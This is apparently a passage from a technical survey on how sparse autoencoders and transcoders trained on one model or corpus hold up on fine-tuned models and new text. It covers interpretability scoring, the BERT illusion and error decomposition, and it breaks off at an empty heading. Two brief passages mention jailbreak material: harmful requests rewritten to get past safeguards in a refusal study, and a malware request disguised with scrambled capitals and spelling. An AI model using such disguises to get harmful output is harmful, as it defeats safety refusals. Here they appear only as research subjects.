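Many recent models are trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics or code problems, with rewards for correct answers. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, tracked latents through such a run on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. For each layer they studied, they trained one TopK dictionary on activations pooled from the starting model and its later checkpoints, so that each latent had the same direction throughout the run.

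The latents' average values changed gradually over 13 checkpoints, and only about ten latents at layer 27 changed substantially. The largest change in any latent's average value was 0.013 at layer 6 and 0.060 at layer 27. The latents that became more active fired on arithmetic operators, LaTeX delimiters and breaks between steps, while those that became less active were more related to the content of the problems.

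Du and colleagues then added the directions of the strengthened latents to the starting model at layer 27. The share of answers that were both correct and in the required format rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, slightly above the trained model's 17.5%. Accuracy regardless of format changed much less. They conclude that short reinforcement learning mainly brings out what the model can already do. Training for another 2,000 steps raised accuracy regardless of format from 30.0% to 40.8%, so longer training also improved the answers themselves.

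This is some evidence that the model reuses old directions, but it is weaker than the steering result suggests. Layer 27 is close to the output, so adding a direction associated with line breaks there may make the model write line breaks even if it made little use of that direction before. More importantly, the dictionary's training data included the trained checkpoints, so the dictionary could have learned a direction that appears only in them. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether a dictionary for the starting model would have transferred.

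Supervised training on reasoning examples seems to give similar results. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models* used crosscoders and found that this training repurposes features that the base and fine-tuned models share and suppresses features that only the base model has. However, the shrinkage described above can also make a weakened concept look as if only the base model has it. Galichin and colleagues cite another study in which a direction already present in a base model caused backtracking (going back on an earlier step), and reasoning training amplified the direction's effect.

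If these findings hold generally, a base-trained dictionary should have many of the directions it needs for a reasoning model. However, none of the three results is a reconstruction score, and the text changes along with the model. Reasoning models write long chains of intermediate steps, which look quite different from web pages. In Galichin and colleagues' experiment, changing the text hurt the dictionary's performance more than changing the model did, so scoring a base model's dictionary on a reasoning model's own output would be more informative than scoring it on the dictionary's training text.

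### Fine-tuning every chat dictionary

Google's approach in Gemma Scope 2 doesn't depend on any one explanation for transfer. McDougall and colleagues started each chat dictionary as a copy of its base counterpart and trained it further on conversations in which the chat model wrote the responses. The copy would need few changes if fine-tuning only made old latents fire in new contexts, and if fine-tuning added directions, the extra training gives the dictionary a chance to learn them. The extra training also exposes the dictionary to chat text, whereas base training used web documents.

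They justify this choice partly by citing Kissane and colleagues for the claim that such transfer preserves both reconstruction and the interpretability of the latents. The Mistral and Qwen results in the previous section support the claim about reconstruction, but Kissane and colleagues had not tested interpretability on their fine-tuned dictionaries.

The technical paper gives no scores for a base dictionary and its chat version on the same conversations, so it doesn't show how much the extra training helped. Its evaluations use pretraining text unless noted otherwise, and its interpretability scores are for base models. Both sets of dictionaries are public, so anyone with enough computing power could make the comparison. Also scoring both dictionaries on the base model with the same conversations would help separate the benefit of chat text from the benefit of adapting to the chat model.

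McDougall and colleagues also expect researchers to compare the latents of the two versions directly. This comparison needs a control, because further training moves a dictionary's latents even when the language model stays the same. *Null-step control for SAE feature drift*, an anonymous work under review, proposes retraining the base dictionary with the identical procedure on activations from the unchanged base model and measuring how far its latents move. For Gemma Scope 2, researchers could continue training a base dictionary on the base model's activations for as long as the chat version was trained. Only movement in the chat version beyond the movement in this control would be evidence of a change in the model or the text.

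## Whether a latent keeps its meaning on new text

A dictionary can reconstruct activations on new text well even when the names researchers gave its latents are no longer accurate. Researchers choose those names by looking at excerpts where a latent fires, usually from a single corpus. A description that fits where the latent fires on web pages may fit poorly on chat transcripts or Japanese text. Strictly speaking, the latent's meaning hasn't changed, because a latent is a fixed function of the text as long as the language model and the dictionary stay fixed. Fine-tuning the language model adds a further problem, since the same text can then make different latents fire.

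### How automated interpretability scoring works

Dictionaries have too many latents for people to label by hand, so language models do most of the labeling. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) introduced this method in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, using GPT-4 to write explanations of GPT-2's neurons. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) built an open version for SAE latents in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*.

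Their pipeline first runs 10 million tokens of RedPajama-v2, a collection of web text, through the language model and records where each latent fires. An explainer model then reads 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each, with the tokens that activate the latent marked and their activation strengths listed, and writes a short description. Finally, a scorer model uses the description to predict where the latent fires in a different set of excerpts.

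Scoring methods differ in what the scorer predicts. In simulation, the original method, it predicts the latent's strength at every token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual strengths. In detection, it predicts only whether the latent fires anywhere in an excerpt. In fuzzing, some tokens in each excerpt are marked, and the scorer predicts whether they are the ones on which the latent fires. Detection and fuzzing cost at most a fifth as much as simulation. When people rated 81 explanations, their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation scores and 0.59 with detection scores.

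An explanation of a latent can be too broad or too narrow. EleutherAI, which built the pipeline, gives the example of a latent that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word 'stop'" covers every firing but also many cases where the latent doesn't fire. The explanation "'stop' after 'don't'" is right whenever it applies but misses the firings after "won't". This narrower explanation might cover 90% of the firings in one corpus and 40% in another, depending on how many follow "don't".

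The choice of excerpts also affects the explanation. Paulo and colleagues found that explanations written from only the strongest firings were concise and worked well for ruling out non-firing excerpts, but poorly for recognising weak firings. They therefore test design choices on 100 firing excerpts per latent, ten from each tenth of the range of strengths, plus 100 non-firing excerpts. In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues use only 14 excerpts per latent: ten random, the two strongest, and two drawn with probability proportional to strength. If the score is plain accuracy, a judge that always answers "doesn't fire" gets 10 out of 14, or 71%.

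### Excerpts, corpus and model

"Held-out" in this literature usually means that the scorer is given excerpts that the explainer was not. The corpus and the language model normally stay the same, though either or both can be new.

| Method | Excerpts | Corpus | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, as usually run | New | Same as for the explanation | Same |
| Detection and fuzzing in Paulo and colleagues' pipeline | New | Same as for the explanation | Same |
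| SAEBench | New | Same as for the explanation | Same |

Excerpts that are new to the scorer may still have been in the dictionary's training data. SAEBench takes its excerpts from 2 million tokens of the dictionaries' training corpus. Paulo and colleagues trained their Llama 3.1 8B dictionaries on RedPajama-v2 and scored them on it too. Their Gemma 2 9B dictionaries came from Gemma Scope and were trained on a different corpus, but the explanations were still both generated and tested on RedPajama-v2 excerpts.

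Paulo and colleagues report that it makes little difference whether the excerpts come from the dictionary's own training corpus, but their average includes only latents that fire often enough to explain. In a Gemma dictionary with 131,000 latents, 15% never fired in 10 million tokens of RedPajama-v2, and 30% fired no more than 200 times. On a version of The Pile, which they consider closer to the dictionary's training data, only 1% never fired and 15% fired fewer than 200 times. The passages were also shorter than in training, and using the training length on RedPajama-v2 reduced the share that never fired from 15% to 5%.

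A change of corpus can therefore remove latents from the evaluation without lowering the average score. The latents most specific to the training text are the most likely to drop out, and an evaluator who doesn't report how many latents didn't fire would miss this. In the smaller dictionary for the same model, which has 16,000 latents, only about 10% fired fewer than 200 times. Paulo and colleagues suggest that the larger dictionary had learned more dataset-specific features.

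### When the concept becomes rare

Suppose a latent fires on 90% of the tokens that show concept A and on 0.1% of all other tokens. If a share $p$ of tokens shows A, the share of firings that are on A is

$$P(A \mid \text{fires}) = \frac{0.9\,p}{0.9\,p + 0.001\,(1-p)}.$$

In a corpus where A makes up 1% of tokens, 90% of the latent's firings are on A, and "fires on A" is a good description. In a corpus where A makes up 0.01% of tokens, only 8% of the firings are on A, and somebody looking at random firings would probably call the latent uninterpretable, even though it responds to A exactly as before.

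If Bricken and colleagues' Arabic latent kept the same firing rates on Arabic and on other text in a corpus with a tenth as much Arabic, the share of its firings on Arabic would fall from 81% to about 30%.

The evaluator's sampling method determines whether a score reveals the change. The table below assumes that each excerpt is a single token and that the judge recognises A perfectly and predicts firing whenever A appears. The last row also assumes that firings on A are ten times as strong as other firings.

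| Measure | A is 1% of tokens | A is 0.01% of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Share of firings on A | 90% | 8% |
| Accuracy, half A and half other tokens | 95% | 95% |
| Accuracy, half firing and half silent tokens, each drawn at random | 95% | 54% |
| Accuracy, SAEBench's mix of 14 | 99.8% | 92% |

Labelled tests of a single latent usually balance the excerpts by concept. Such a test can't detect the problem, because half of its excerpts always contain A. Balancing by whether the latent fires can detect it, but only if the firing excerpts are sampled at random. SAEBench oversamples strong firings, so most of its firing excerpts are still on A even when 92% of all firings are on something else.

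Balancing by firing hides errors in the opposite direction, where an explanation fits excerpts on which the latent is silent. Suppose an explanation fits every firing excerpt and 1% of the silent ones. Its accuracy is 99.5% on equal numbers of each. But if the latent fires in one out of 10,000 excerpts of ordinary text, about 99% of the excerpts that fit the explanation don't make it fire.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, by Huang, Geiger and colleagues, sets a stricter standard by testing whether a neuron fires on "all and only" the inputs that its explanation describes. Estimates for both the "all" and the "only" need to be weighted by how often each kind of excerpt occurs in the text of interest. An evaluator can still oversample rare cases to save money, as long as the weights correct for it.

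### The BERT illusion

Explanations based on one corpus had already misled researchers before SAEs were widely applied to language models. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) examined single neurons in the final layer of BERT, an early Google language model, and listed the ten sentences that most activated each one.

The top sentences for neuron 221 had a different theme in each of three datasets, and any one of those themes would have supported a confident label for the neuron. In questions from Quora, the top sentences asked about the meaning of songs. In a question-answering dataset drawn from Wikipedia, they were mostly about historical events and began with a date. In sentences from novels, they described characters taking things out of pockets and bags.

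To find out how common this was, annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether they were top activations or random picks. Two annotators both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, compared with 14% of the sets of randomly picked sentences. The average neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets. Random directions in the activation space showed patterns about as often as neurons did, in 82% of sets.

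Bolukbasi and colleagues propose three causes. First, each dataset covers a narrow slice of possible sentences and occupies its own region of BERT's activation space. Second, similar sentences lie close together within a region, so the ten sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to be neighbours and have something in common. Third, annotators sometimes see patterns that aren't there.

They also found directions that keep their meaning across datasets. They tested whether a word became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rose. This held for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs within a single dataset, but for only 1.9% in all four datasets, which is still far more than chance would produce.

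SAE latents should be less prone to the illusion. A dense direction has ten top sentences on every dataset, even one that lacks the concept it encodes, whereas a latent with a threshold can be inactive on the whole dataset. But an evaluator who ranks excerpts separately within each corpus loses part of this advantage, because the top ten from a corpus that lacks the concept may all be very weak activations. TopK dictionaries are more prone to the illusion because every token has to activate some latents. Comparing absolute activation strengths across corpora helps, but in BERT the ranges of the top ten activations overlapped for 38% of dataset pairs, so strength alone would not always reveal the illusion.

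*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found a result similar to the one for random directions. It trained dictionaries with some components, such as the encoder or the decoder, kept at random values. On 200 latents per dictionary, these partly random dictionaries had automated interpretability scores comparable to those of fully trained ones. A high score on one corpus is therefore weak evidence that training found a concept the model uses, and weaker evidence that the explanation will hold elsewhere.

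### The same latents on four corpora

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether SAE latents keep their meaning on new text. It scored the same latents on The Pile, C4 (general web text), Wikipedia and GitHub code. The dictionaries were for Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B Instruct, an open chat model, and each experiment aimed for about 250 active latents.

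The averages changed moderately. For Pythia, the mean detection score ranged from 0.655 to 0.688 across the four corpora, where 0.5 is chance, and the mean simulation score from 0.567 to 0.705. Scores for individual latents were much less stable. Van der Ben and colleagues measured this with the intraclass correlation,

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}},$$

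where the numerator is the variance between latents and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance of one latent's score across conditions. A value near 1 means that latents keep their relative scores, and a value near 0 means that a score reveals almost nothing about the latent. They also varied the random draw of excerpts within a corpus, the explainer model and the wording of the explanation.

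| What varied | Pythia, simulation | Pythia, detection | Apertus, simulation | Apertus, detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.41 |
| Draw of excerpts | −0.02 | 0.18 | −0.05 | 0.07 |
| Explainer model | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.85 |
| Wording | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

The corpus row is weaker evidence that latents change their meaning than it looks. The row below it shows that redrawing the excerpts from the same corpus changes the scores about as much, so most of the apparent effect of a new corpus could be sampling noise. For detection on Apertus, changing the corpus even appears to matter less than redrawing from one corpus. That makes little sense, because a new corpus also means new excerpts. The two experiments presumably differed in some other way, and small differences between these rows probably don't mean much.

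Van der Ben and colleagues make a similar point about The Pile and C4. Both contain general web text, so few latents should be specific to one of them. Yet they found that the ten latents with the best simulation scores on one corpus overlapped less with the top ten on the other than chance would give. They take this as a sign of noise in which excerpts get sampled. The sample from each corpus had only 10,000 sequences of 32 tokens, so a latent that fires once in 50,000 tokens would fire about six times.

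Averaging over several draws would help. If one draw has a reliability of $r$ and the errors are independent, the average of $k$ draws has a reliability of

$$\frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}.$$

With $r = 0.18$, as for detection on Pythia, it takes about 14 draws to reach 0.75, which van der Ben and colleagues count as good. A study of whether individual latents keep their meaning on a new corpus would need roughly that many draws to separate the effect of the corpus from noise.

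A test of whether latents keep their meaning would also need a different design. Van der Ben and colleagues wrote new explanations for each corpus, so a latent like BERT's neuron 221 could be explained as "songs" on one corpus and "dates" on another and still score well on both. They report that explanations of the same latent remained similar across conditions by two automatic measures of text similarity. This is some evidence against such drastic changes, but its strength depends on how similar the explanations of unrelated latents are by the same measures.

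The direct test is to write an explanation of the latent using one corpus and score it on another, with repeated samples from the original corpus as a control. A drop in score beyond the control's variation would mean that the explanation doesn't carry over, though the fault could still lie in the explanation rather than the latent. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) argues for leaving out the written explanation and treating a latent as interpretable if a person can intuitively tell examples where it fires from examples where it doesn't. To test a latent on new text this way, a judge would see examples of it firing on The Pile and then try to pick out the examples where it fires on GitHub code. If the judge succeeded where the written explanation had failed, that would suggest the explanation was badly worded.

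### Answerability in Gemma 2

Another way to test a latent is to use it as a classifier for a concept with known labels. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) did this in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* for answerability, meaning whether the model has what it needs to answer a question. They used Gemma Scope dictionaries with 131,000 latents, trained on layers 20 and 31 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 itself, so there was no mismatch between base and instruction-tuned versions.

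They recorded every latent's value at the last token of each of 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a dataset of passages with questions about them, and looked for single latents that predicted whether the question could be answered from the passage. For each of the best latents, they fitted only a slope and an intercept. They compared these latents with a linear probe, a classifier trained on the whole activation vector with the same examples, and tested both on other datasets without retraining. The table gives the results at layer 31.

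| Test set | Examples | What makes a question unanswerable | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 1,800 | The passage lacks the answer | Best latents about 80%, probe about 90% |
| IDK | 484 | As in SQuAD, with short passages | A few latents match the probe |
| Equations | 2,000 | A variable has no given value | Several latents and the probe do well |
| Celebrities | 600 | It asks the age of an invented person | A few latents do fairly well, the probe badly |
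| BoolQ | 2,000 | The passage doesn't settle a yes/no question | Latents do badly |

Searching through 131,000 latents doesn't explain the 80% accuracy on SQuAD, because the best of that many useless latents would reach only about 55% on 2,000 balanced examples by luck. But success on SQuAD didn't reliably predict success on other datasets. Heindrich and colleagues describe the transfer as ranging from almost random to better than the linear probe.

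For each dataset, a search on that dataset found a latent with an accuracy above 80%. So the dictionary contained the relevant information, but the latents that worked at layer 20 for BoolQ, the equations and the celebrities were not the ones a search on SQuAD found. Combining up to five latents improved accuracy on SQuAD but did not beat the best single latent on the other datasets.

Heindrich and colleagues suspect that part of the problem is the dictionary splitting answerability into several narrow latents. The model may also have no single concept of answerability. Noticing that a variable is undefined and failing to recognise a name could be quite different computations that share an English label. The linear probe's failure on celebrities fits this second explanation, because the probe could use any direction in the activation vector, and training on SQuAD still didn't find one that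 also worked on celebrities. If that explanation is right, the latents kept their meaning and the researchers' label was too broad from the start.

The main results use each latent's value before the JumpReLU threshold, which is a position along one direction. After the threshold, fewer latents were useful because many were inactive, though some still generalised well. Most users of a dictionary read only the active latents, so they would have fewer candidates to choose from.

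The linear probes were also an unstable baseline. Heindrich and colleagues trained ten probes on different samples of SQuAD. The probes had similar directions, but their accuracy on the other datasets varied widely. When one latent is compared with one probe on new data, either could therefore do better, depending on the sample used to train the probe. Rewording the prompt in five ways made little difference to latents or probes, so the failures came from larger changes than phrasing. Training on BoolQ instead of SQuAD mostly made transfer worse, and BoolQ's unanswerable questions are all of one type.

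Heindrich and colleagues also summarise an earlier Anthropic experiment on a simpler task, recognising text about biological weapons. Classifiers built on SAE latents were competitive with linear probes but more brittle. The SAE-based classifiers could lose accuracy when the training data for the language model, the SAE and the classifier differed in format, but they could generalise well to other languages in specific settings. Heindrich and colleagues point out that this task is mostly about vocabulary, whereas answerability often depends on background knowledge, so good transfer on this task doesn't imply good transfer on answerability.

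### Refusal in other languages

A small study posted on a forum found that many latents associated with refusal in English had weaker or reversed associations in Japanese, Dutch and Spanish. It used 200 harmful requests, each with a second version designed to get past the model's safeguards, and GPT-4o mini translated them into the other three languages. For each latent in a 16,000-latent dictionary for Gemma 2 2B's chat model, the study measured whether a higher value went along with refusal. One latent predicted refusal in English (regression coefficient +0.98) but compliance in Japanese (−0.79).

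This is weak evidence that latents change their meaning. With 16,000 latents and a significance threshold of 5%, up to about 800 would pass the test in English by chance. Their coefficients would scatter around zero in any new sample, even in English, and about half would change sign. A second set of English requests would have shown how much of the pattern came from selection.

The labels are also uncertain. GPT-4o mini judged refusal from the first 30 tokens of each response, and a commenter suggested that Japanese refusals may open with a polite preamble and get cut off before the refusal. Nobody checked the translations, and the write-up gives the latent's position both as layer 12 and as the final layer. Even if the sign change were replicated, the latent might only be responding to a topic or phrase that went along with refusal in the English requests.

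*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that labels for latents must hold across contexts to help with debugging a model, and cites a refusal feature from chat data that failed to generalise to web text. The example appears to be the earlier refusal experiment on Qwen, which compared two dictionaries and so can't show that a latent changes meaning on new text.

### Old explanations in a chat model

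Kissane and colleagues didn't test whether explanations written for a base model still hold in its chat version. To test this, an evaluator would write explanations from how the latents fire on the base model, run the same held-out excerpts through both models, and score the explanations on each. Only the language model would differ between the two scores.

An average over random excerpts could overstate the result. Suppose the two models activate the same latents on 85% of tokens and share 50 of 100 active latents on each of the rest, within the range Galichin and colleagues found. If the changes are spread evenly over latents, 7.5% of a typical latent's firings in the chat model are on tokens where it was silent in the base model. An explanation that was perfect for the base model would still score about 96% on a balanced detection test. All of its errors would be on the tokens where fine-tuning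 changed the active latents most, so those tokens need a separate score.

Some concepts may also be much clearer in the chat model than in the base model. When Heindrich and colleagues repeated their search on base models and on the smaller Gemma 2 2B, the best latents detected answerability with only about 70% accuracy. An explanation of such a latent based on its activations in the base model could be vague or wrong even if the latent is useful in the chat model.

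A latent's effect on the output gives a different kind of evidence. Paulo and colleagues describe a Gemma latent that makes the model write words associated with reputation, although the text that activates it has no simple pattern and its detection score is only 0.6. Their intervention score measures how much more probability a scorer model assigns to the explanation when given text generated with the latent switched on than when given ordinary output. For a fair comparison, they match interventions by the size of the change in the model's predictions. Latents with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores, so some that look meaningless from their inputs have a recognisable effect on the output.

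Running the same intervention in a base model and its chat version would test whether the effect persists after fine-tuning. Whether the latent still activates in the same contexts depends on the layers before the dictionary and would need a separate test.

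## Transcoders on new text and on fine-tuned models

The transfer results so far are for SAEs, and transcoders may behave differently. An SAE reconstructs its own input, so when new text or fine-tuning changes an activation vector, the encoder receives the changed vector and may still have latents that fit it. A transcoder predicts an MLP layer's output from the layer's input, so it must have learned what the layer does with that input, and its training covers only inputs like those from the training text.

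Suppose an MLP takes a single number $x$ and outputs $\max(x, 0)$, and every training input is positive. A transcoder that copies its input has zero error on the training data and on held-out text from the same source. But at $x = -1$, the MLP outputs 0 and the transcoder outputs −1. An SAE that copies the MLP's output would be right on all these inputs. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic's paper on following a model's computation through transcoder latents, similarly warns that a transcoder with zero error on its training distribution might still have learned a fundamentally different function and have large errors elsewhere.

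### Plain, skip and cross-layer transcoders

A plain transcoder computes

$$T(\mathbf{x}) = \mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}\,\sigma(\mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}},$$

where $\mathbf{x}$ is now the MLP's input. Training minimises $\|\text{MLP}(\mathbf{x}) - T(\mathbf{x})\|_2^2$ while keeping the latents sparse.

A skip transcoder adds a matrix that connects the input directly to the output:

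$$T_{\text{skip}}(\mathbf{x}) = T(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{W}_{\text{skip}}\,\mathbf{x}.$$

The skip matrix can represent whatever part of the MLP is roughly linear, so the latents only need to represent the rest. It acts on every token and doesn't count towards L0. McDougall and colleagues found that skip connections lowered FVU at a given L0 on pretraining text, though the advantage may not hold elsewhere. The copying transcoder in the example above is a skip transcoder with $W_{\text{skip}} = 1$ and no active latents. A plain transcoder with one ReLU latent would have given the correct output for negative inputs too.

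A cross-layer transcoder covers all the MLP layers at once. In Ameisen and colleagues' version, the latents at layer $k$ take their input from the residual stream there and contribute to the MLP outputs of layer $k$ and every later layer:

$$\mathbf{a}^k = \text{JumpReLU}(\mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}^k\,\mathbf{x}^k), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{y}}^\ell = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}^{k \to \ell}\,\mathbf{a}^k.$$

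Here $\mathbf{x}^k$ is the residual stream at layer $k$, and $\hat{\mathbf{y}}^\ell$ is the estimate of the MLP output at layer $\ell$. The training loss sums the squared errors over all layers and adds a sparsity penalty.

This design could make transfer harder. Suppose a latent at layer 1 helps to predict the output of layer 5 because layer 3 usually processes the latent's concept in a particular way. If fine-tuning changes layer 3, the prediction can fail even if layer 5's weights and the latent's input are unchanged. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this kind of shortcut in a toy model whose true computation is known. The transcoder replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps, which matched the model's behaviour but misrepresented how the model produced it. Common sparsity penalties can encourage such shortcuts. The paper's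 evidence from real language models is preliminary.

### Separating the two sources of error

Let $\text{MLP}$ be the original layer, $\text{MLP}'$ the same layer after fine-tuning, and $\mathbf{x}'$ the layer's input in the fine-tuned model. Adding and subtracting $\text{MLP}(\mathbf{x}')$ splits the transcoder's error into two parts:

$$\text{MLP}'(\mathbf{x}') - T(\mathbf{x}') = \underbrace{\text{MLP}'(\mathbf{x}') - \text{MLP}(\mathbf{x}')}_{\mathbf{u}} + \underbrace{\text{MLP}(\mathbf{x}') - T(\mathbf{x}')}_{\mathbf{v}}.$$

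The length of a sum is at most the sum of the lengths, so

$$\|\text{MLP}'(\mathbf{x}') - T(\mathbf{x}')\| \;\le\; \|\mathbf{u}\| + \|\mathbf{v}\|.$$

The vector $\mathbf{u}$ is the change in the layer itself, and $\mathbf{v}$ is the transcoder's error in imitating the original layer on the new inputs. If only the text changes, $\mathbf{u}$ is zero.

To measure both, an evaluator runs the fine-tuned model on some text and saves the layer's input and output at each token. The evaluator then passes the saved inputs through the original MLP and the transcoder to get the other two outputs. This takes little compute because each is a single layer. The evaluator also needs the transcoder's error in the base model on the same text, because $\mathbf{v}$ includes errors that existed before fine-tuning.

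| Average squared error | What it measures |
|---|---|
| $\|\text{MLP}(\mathbf{x}) - T(\mathbf{x})\|^2$ | The transcoder's error in the base model |
| $\|\text{MLP}(\mathbf{x}') - T(\mathbf{x}')\|^2$ | The same error on the fine-tuned model's inputs |
| $\|\text{MLP}'(\mathbf{x}') - \text{MLP}(\mathbf{x}')\|^2$ | The change in the layer |
| $\|\text{MLP}'(\mathbf{x}') - T(\mathbf{x}')\|^2$ | The total error in the fine-tuned model |

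The shift in inputs causes the increase from the first row to the second. If this shift is the main problem, more training on chat text could fix it, even with the original MLP's outputs as targets. If the layer itself has changed a lot, the transcoder needs the new layer's outputs as targets.

The bound can be quite loose. If $\mathbf{u}$ has 20% of the target's length and $\mathbf{v}$ has 50%, the bound allows an error of 70% of the length, or 49% of the squared length. If the two are at right angles, the squared error is only 29%, and if they point in opposite directions it is 9%. On average,

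$$\mathbb{E}\|\mathbf{u} + \mathbf{v}\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\|\mathbf{u}\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\|\mathbf{v}\|^2 + 2\,\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{v}],$$

so reporting all four averages also reveals how far the two parts reinforce or cancel each other.

An SAE trained on the MLP's outputs has an advantage over the transcoder when fine-tuning makes the layer produce an old direction in a new context, because that direction is in the SAE's input and the matching latent can fire. The transcoder's input may not reflect the change at all. If fine-tuning alters only this one MLP, $\mathbf{x}'$ equals $\mathbf{x}$, so the transcoder's latents fire at the same strengths as in the base model. L0 is also unchanged, so it can't be used to detect that the transcoder now approximates the wrong function. Transcoders could therefore transfer poorly even if the feature-drift hypothesis is true.

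Transcoders may have less trouble with outlier-norm tokens. Lieberum and colleagues trained theirs on inputs taken just after a normalization step that gives every vector the same length. Very long residual vectors activated thousands of latents in the Mistral and Qwen SAEs because of their length, which can't happen in these transcoders. A vector's direction may still differ from those in the training data. The normalization also has learned scaling factors, which Lieberum and colleagues merged into the MLP's weights. If an evaluator does the same for the fine-tuned model, any change in those factors counts as part of $\mathbf{u}$.

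Delta loss has an exact version of the same split. Let $\text{CE}(g)$ be the fine-tuned model's cross-entropy with $g$ in place of this MLP. Then

$$\text{CE}(T) - \text{CE}(\text{MLP}') = \big[\text{CE}(\text{MLP}) - \text{CE}(\text{MLP}')\big] + \big[\text{CE}(T) - \text{CE}(\text{MLP})\big].$$

The first bracket is the effect of undoing the fine-tuning in this layer, as a perfect base-trained transcoder would. On text like the pretraining data, undoing it could easily lower the loss, as may have happened with Qwen's base-trained SAE. KL divergence is therefore the safer measure here too.

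### Transcoders compared with SAEs

Even on familiar text, it isn't clear how transcoders compare with SAEs. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) reports that transcoders trained on models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters were at least on par with SAEs in sparsity, faithfulness to the model and interpretability. Lieberum and colleagues trained a set of transcoders on the Gemma 2 2B base model and found the reverse of the GPT-2 small result. At the same L0, the transcoders raised the model's loss more than SAEs trained on the MLP outputs did.

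Lieberum and colleagues suggest four possible reasons:

- Transcoders may scale less well to larger models or to newer designs, such as Gemma 2's gated MLPs.
- JumpReLU may help SAEs more than it helps transcoders.
- One of the two teams may have made an implementation error.
- Other training details may favour SAEs. Dunefsky and colleagues used a low learning rate and no method for preventing dead latents, unlike more recent SAE work.

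The Gemma result would be expected from the difference in inputs, since the SAE's input is the same vector it has to output. But these two comparisons aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. For transfer tests, the safest reference is another transcoder trained directly on the fine-tuned model. Otherwise, a general weakness of transcoders could be mistaken for a failure to transfer.

### Replacing every MLP at once

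Researchers often want to replace all of a model's MLPs with transcoders so that they can trace a whole computation through latents. Ameisen and colleagues call the result a replacement model. They trained cross-layer transcoders for a small 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

| Model | Latents | Training tokens | L0 | Normalized error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer model | 10 million | About 3 billion | 88 | 11.5% |
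| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | About 16 billion | 235 | 21.7% |

These transcoders have far fewer training tokens per latent than the Gemma Scope SAEs. All 10 million latents can contribute to the small model's last layer, so the earlier regression estimate, $2m/N$, gives a generalization gap of about 0.7% of the error at that layer. This is about 50 times the estimate for the widest Gemma Scope dictionary, but still small.

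With its largest transcoder in place, the 18-layer model had the same most likely next token as the original model on 50% of test prompts. The prompts came from The Pile without its books, and Ameisen and colleagues kept only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. This excludes the easy tokens, so agreement would probably be higher on ordinary text.

An average error of 11.5% is enough to change half of the predictions because the errors build up from layer to layer. Training used the original model's activations, but each layer of the replacement model gets inputs that earlier reconstruction errors have altered. Ameisen and colleagues describe these inputs as off-distribution, so there is a distribution shift even on the training text.

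A simple bound for transcoders that each replace one layer illustrates the build-up. Let $e_\ell$ be the distance between the two models' residual streams after layer $\ell$. Suppose every transcoder adds an error of length at most $\varepsilon$, and a difference in a layer's input changes the combined attention and MLP output by at most $K$ times as much. Then

$$e_\ell \le (1 + K)\,e_{\ell-1} + \varepsilon, \qquad\text{so}\qquad e_L \le \varepsilon\,\frac{(1+K)^L - 1}{K}.$$

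With 17 transcoders and $K = 0.1$, the final error can reach about $40\varepsilon$. If $K$ were zero and the errors were at right angles to each other, it would be about $4\varepsilon$. In practice, $\varepsilon$ tends to grow from layer to layer as the inputs move away from the training data. In a fine-tuned model, every layer would also add its own $\mathbf{u}$.

To avoid this problem when studying a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues use a local replacement model. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* explains that this model adds each layer's reconstruction error back in, which preserves the original MLP outputs. The final output then matches the original model's exactly, however bad the transcoder is. An exact match in a chat model would therefore not show that a transcoder trained on the base model works there. A better check is how much of the influence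 on the output comes from the added errors, which Ameisen and colleagues display as separate error nodes.

The errors can dominate on unusual text. Ameisen and colleagues describe a model refusing a malware request that was disguised with scrambled capitals and spelling. Nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal. They think the transcoder did badly because the prompt was so unlike ordinary text. This is only one prompt, but safety researchers might well want to study inputs like it.

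Ameisen and colleagues also changed activations in the 18-layer model and in its local replacement and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. They differed considerably more after further layers, especially in size. So a replacement model that exactly matches the original on a prompt can still respond quite differently when activations are changed.

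### Evidence from fine-tuned models

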